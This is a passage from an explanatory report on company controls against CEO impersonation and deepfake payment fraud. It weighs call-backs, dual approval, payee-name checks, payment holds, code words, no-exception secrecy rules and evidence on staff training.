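Two approvers can catch fewer frauds than one if the first relaxes because someone else will look at the payment later. If that raises the first approver's miss rate from 10 to 15 per cent, and the second still relies on the first in 80 per cent of cases, 12.3 per cent of frauds get through, compared with 10 per cent for one careful person working alone. All these numbers are invented, and real miss rates are unknown.

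At Mississippi Silicon, three employees took part in approving the transfers to the false supplier. They all relied on the same forged emails, so involving more people did not provide an independent check.

The second approver should therefore start from different evidence, as the New York bank's back office presumably did. Kukreja, an adviser whom Barron (2025) quotes in the Irish Times, says that different people should make the checks, using contact details the company already has on file. It would also help if the first approver couldn't choose the second and the second made the call-back.

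Dual approval takes staff time on every large payment, and a small company may have only one person in its finance department. The check also fails when colleagues share passwords to cover for each other during holidays.

### Does the account belong to the right company?

Someone should also check the recipient's account before a first payment. Brinsa suggests in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* that a person who wasn't on the call should confirm the account using information the callers didn't supply. For an ordinary supplier, that means phoning a number from an old contract or an official register.

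An invented acquisition is harder to check this way because the recipient may be a real company that the fraudsters control, and whoever answers its phone will confirm the account number. The checker has to ask why this company should receive the money. A genuine takeover has a contract and usually a file in the legal department, and the recipient should appear in both. This check could take a day or more, which is reasonable for a first payment of $5 million but not for a small order of office supplies.

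Banks can automatically compare the recipient's name with the name on the account. British banks introduced such checks for domestic payments in 2020. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer them free of charge before a customer authorises a transfer in euros. The sending bank passes the name and account number to the receiving bank, which replies within seconds that they match, nearly match or don't match. After a near match, the customer sees the account holder's actual name. The customer can still make the payment after a warning, and a business can opt out of the check when it submits many payments in one batch.

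These name checks probably would not have helped the six companies whose losses prosecutors have itemised. Five are American, and banks in the United States have no general duty to compare names. The sixth is British, but the British check covers only domestic payments, and the United Kingdom is not among the nine countries where prosecutors say the money arrived. Even a universal check would not stop the payment if the false lawyer told the employee to pay a mule company under its own name.

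### Delays and limits

A hold delays an approved payment for a set time, which gives someone a chance to become suspicious. The Irish NCSC advises companies to delay large payments by default. Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to delay a domestic payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

The two thefts in Singapore give some idea of how long a hold would need to be. The finance director who sent over $499,000 in March 2025 realised his mistake the next day, so a two-day hold would have saved all of it. The $36.3 million theft of April 2026 lasted four days, so the same hold would have saved only the most recent transfers. Fraudsters who knew about the hold would try to keep the employee convinced for longer, perhaps by staying in touch until the money moved. A hold works best if somebody has to take a step during it, such as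 making the call-back.

Limits on amounts reduce the loss even when nobody detects the fraud. A limit on each payment is easy to get around by splitting the sum. Arup lost HK$200 million in 15 transfers averaging about HK$13 million. A weekly limit on the total paid to new recipients is much harder to avoid. The company will sometimes need to exceed it for a real deal, and whoever can raise it becomes a target, so raising it should require a second person and a call-back.

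Companies can also restrict who may send large sums, which leaves fewer people for a fraudster to deceive. *Cyber attacks rise, NCSC issues new guidance* (Communicate Magazine, 2024) summarises guidance in which the British NCSC recommends this. But the alleged New York group looked for employees with this authority, and job titles on a website or LinkedIn often show who has it.

### Code words

In its May 2025 warning, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase, and the FBI (2025) repeated the advice that December. Companies can do the same. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, recommends code words and one-time passwords for sensitive business processes that rely on video or audio to verify identity.

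A code word is free and takes seconds to use, but it is easy to reveal. A nervous employee may say it first, or an impostor may phone the real chief executive, pose as the employee and ask for it. Anyone who knows the word can also leak it, so one word for the whole finance department is weaker than a separate word for each pair of people. One-time codes from an app prevent reuse, but an impostor can still try to get a fresh code from the executive and read it out in the minute or so before it expires.

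People also forget code words they never use. If a boss can't remember the word, the employee will probably make an exception, and a fraudster can pretend to have forgotten it too. A code word can expose an impostor quickly, but the company should still call back before it sends a large sum.

### Secrecy should never suspend a check

All these controls fail if the employee believes that a confidentiality agreement forbids them. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving Impersonation Of Companies’ Senior Executives* (2026) describes at least ten cases since January 2025, with losses of at least S$13.5 million. Fraudsters had victims sign nondisclosure agreements to keep them from checking with colleagues. According to the police, victims discovered the fraud after asking the real chief executive or supervisor about the project, a question that could have exposed it before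 the transfer.

A company can adopt a rule that neither a confidentiality agreement nor an executive may suspend a payment check. The Swiss NCSC recommends allowing no exceptions, especially for instructions from senior management. The rule has to exist before the fraudsters call, because an employee they have already persuaded is unlikely to come up with it.

Companies can still keep real deals confidential under such a rule. The person who confirms a payment needs to know the amount, the recipient and who ordered it, but not which company is for sale. If even that is too sensitive, the board can name two or three people in advance who may know about any deal, such as the head of the legal department. An employee could then always take the supposed NDA to one of them. The alleged "Lawyer Call" script included an answer for employees who asked whether any colleague had signed, but the head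 of the legal department could still have told them that there was no deal.

### The alleged scheme, control by control

The table applies each control to the usual steps of the New York scheme as prosecutors describe it, assuming the company had the control and staff used it. No public account shows which controls the victims had.

| Control | Where it would have interrupted the scheme | Likely result | How it could still fail |
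|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions for secrecy | When the NDA arrived | Lets the other checks go ahead | Staff don't believe the rule applies to the boss |
| Call-back to the chief executive | After the first email or call | Stops it | Employee uses a number from the email |
| Code word | During the chief executive's call | Stops it | Employee gives the word away or accepts an excuse |
| Call to the law firm's switchboard | After the referral to the lawyer | Stops it | Employee calls the number the impostors gave |
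| Separate check of the recipient | After the lawyer gave the account details | Probably stops it | Checker confirms only that the account exists |
| Payee-name check by the bank | When the employee entered the payment | Probably no effect | Name and account belong to the same mule company |
| Dual approval | Before the payment's release | May stop it | Second approver relies on the first |
| Limit on totals to new recipients | Before the payment's release | Reduces the loss | Someone raises the limit for the "deal" |
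| Hold on first payments | After approval | Stops it only if someone becomes suspicious in time | Callers keep the employee convinced |

Detection software is not in the table because its main use is to prompt one of these checks. The call-back's advantage is that it would have worked at the start, before the employee had signed anything or spent an afternoon helping the supposed chief executive. Dual approval comes much later, but it doesn't depend on the employee the fraudsters have worked to persuade.

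### What training achieves

Most guidance also recommends staff training, but large trials have found little benefit from the usual kind. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best of these trials. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated scam emails to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system in San Diego. Some of those who clicked on a link saw a training page, while a control group saw only an error message. The trained employees' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

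This is partly because people ignored the material, in most cases spending less than a minute on the training page. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail later tests, but conscientious people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to read their email carefully.

In an earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of a Swiss company for 15 months. Those who got a voluntary training page after failing a test became more likely to fall for later phishing emails. The researchers suggest that the training may have given them a false sense of security.

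Defenders of training reply that clicks are the wrong measure, because a company also benefits when employees report suspicious emails. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, about 21 per cent of employees with recent training reported a simulated scam email, compared with a usual rate of about 5 per cent, while training had only a small effect on clicks. These figures don't come from a randomised trial, so the recently trained employees may have differed in other ways. Lain and his colleagues found that employees with a button for reporting suspicious emails kept using it throughout the study, and that the first reports often arrived within minutes.

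All these studies are about links in emails, which people click on in a second or two. None tested whether an accountant would phone the chief executive back before wiring $3 million. The results are a good reason to doubt that a yearly slideshow will prevent CEO fraud, but they are weaker evidence on whether it helps to practise a specific action, such as politely ending a call and dialling the number in the directory. Reporting a strange request may matter more here than reporting an ordinary scam email, because it involves telling a colleague, which the alleged script was designed to prevent.

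### Backing the employee who delays the boss

A call-back is technically easy but can be socially difficult. The employee has to tell someone who sounds like the chief executive that the payment will wait. If the caller is the chief executive, the employee has questioned the boss and perhaps annoyed someone who decides on promotions. Paying quickly may seem safer, because most urgent requests from executives are genuine.

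The Swiss NCSC wants companies to treat healthy scepticism as a strength, not as disobedience. The British bank NatWest advises them to make sure staff feel able to approach senior people to verify a request. Brinsa goes a little further and argues that the company should back an employee who holds a wire even when the caller really is the boss. This case matters most because employees will be criticised for a delay only if the request was genuine.

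Delaying a genuine payment usually costs very little. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, holding back $5 million for a day costs about $700. Missing a deadline could cost more, but companies normally agree the closing date of an acquisition well in advance, and an executive who knows that a call-back is coming can allow time for it.

General encouragement is unlikely to be enough, so the chief executive could personally tell finance staff that they must call back to confirm a payment request, even if he or she sounds angry, and then take those calls without complaint. Executives could also make occasional test requests and thank the employees who delay them. One public reprimand for slowness would probably undo much of this.

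Employees who have already paid also need support. The Irish NCSC tells people not to feel embarrassed about falling for a scam, and warns that most funds are unrecoverable unless someone raises the alarm within the first few hours. An employee who expects to be fired, or to face a lawsuit like the one Peebles Media brought, has a reason to hope the deal was real and delay reporting the payment.
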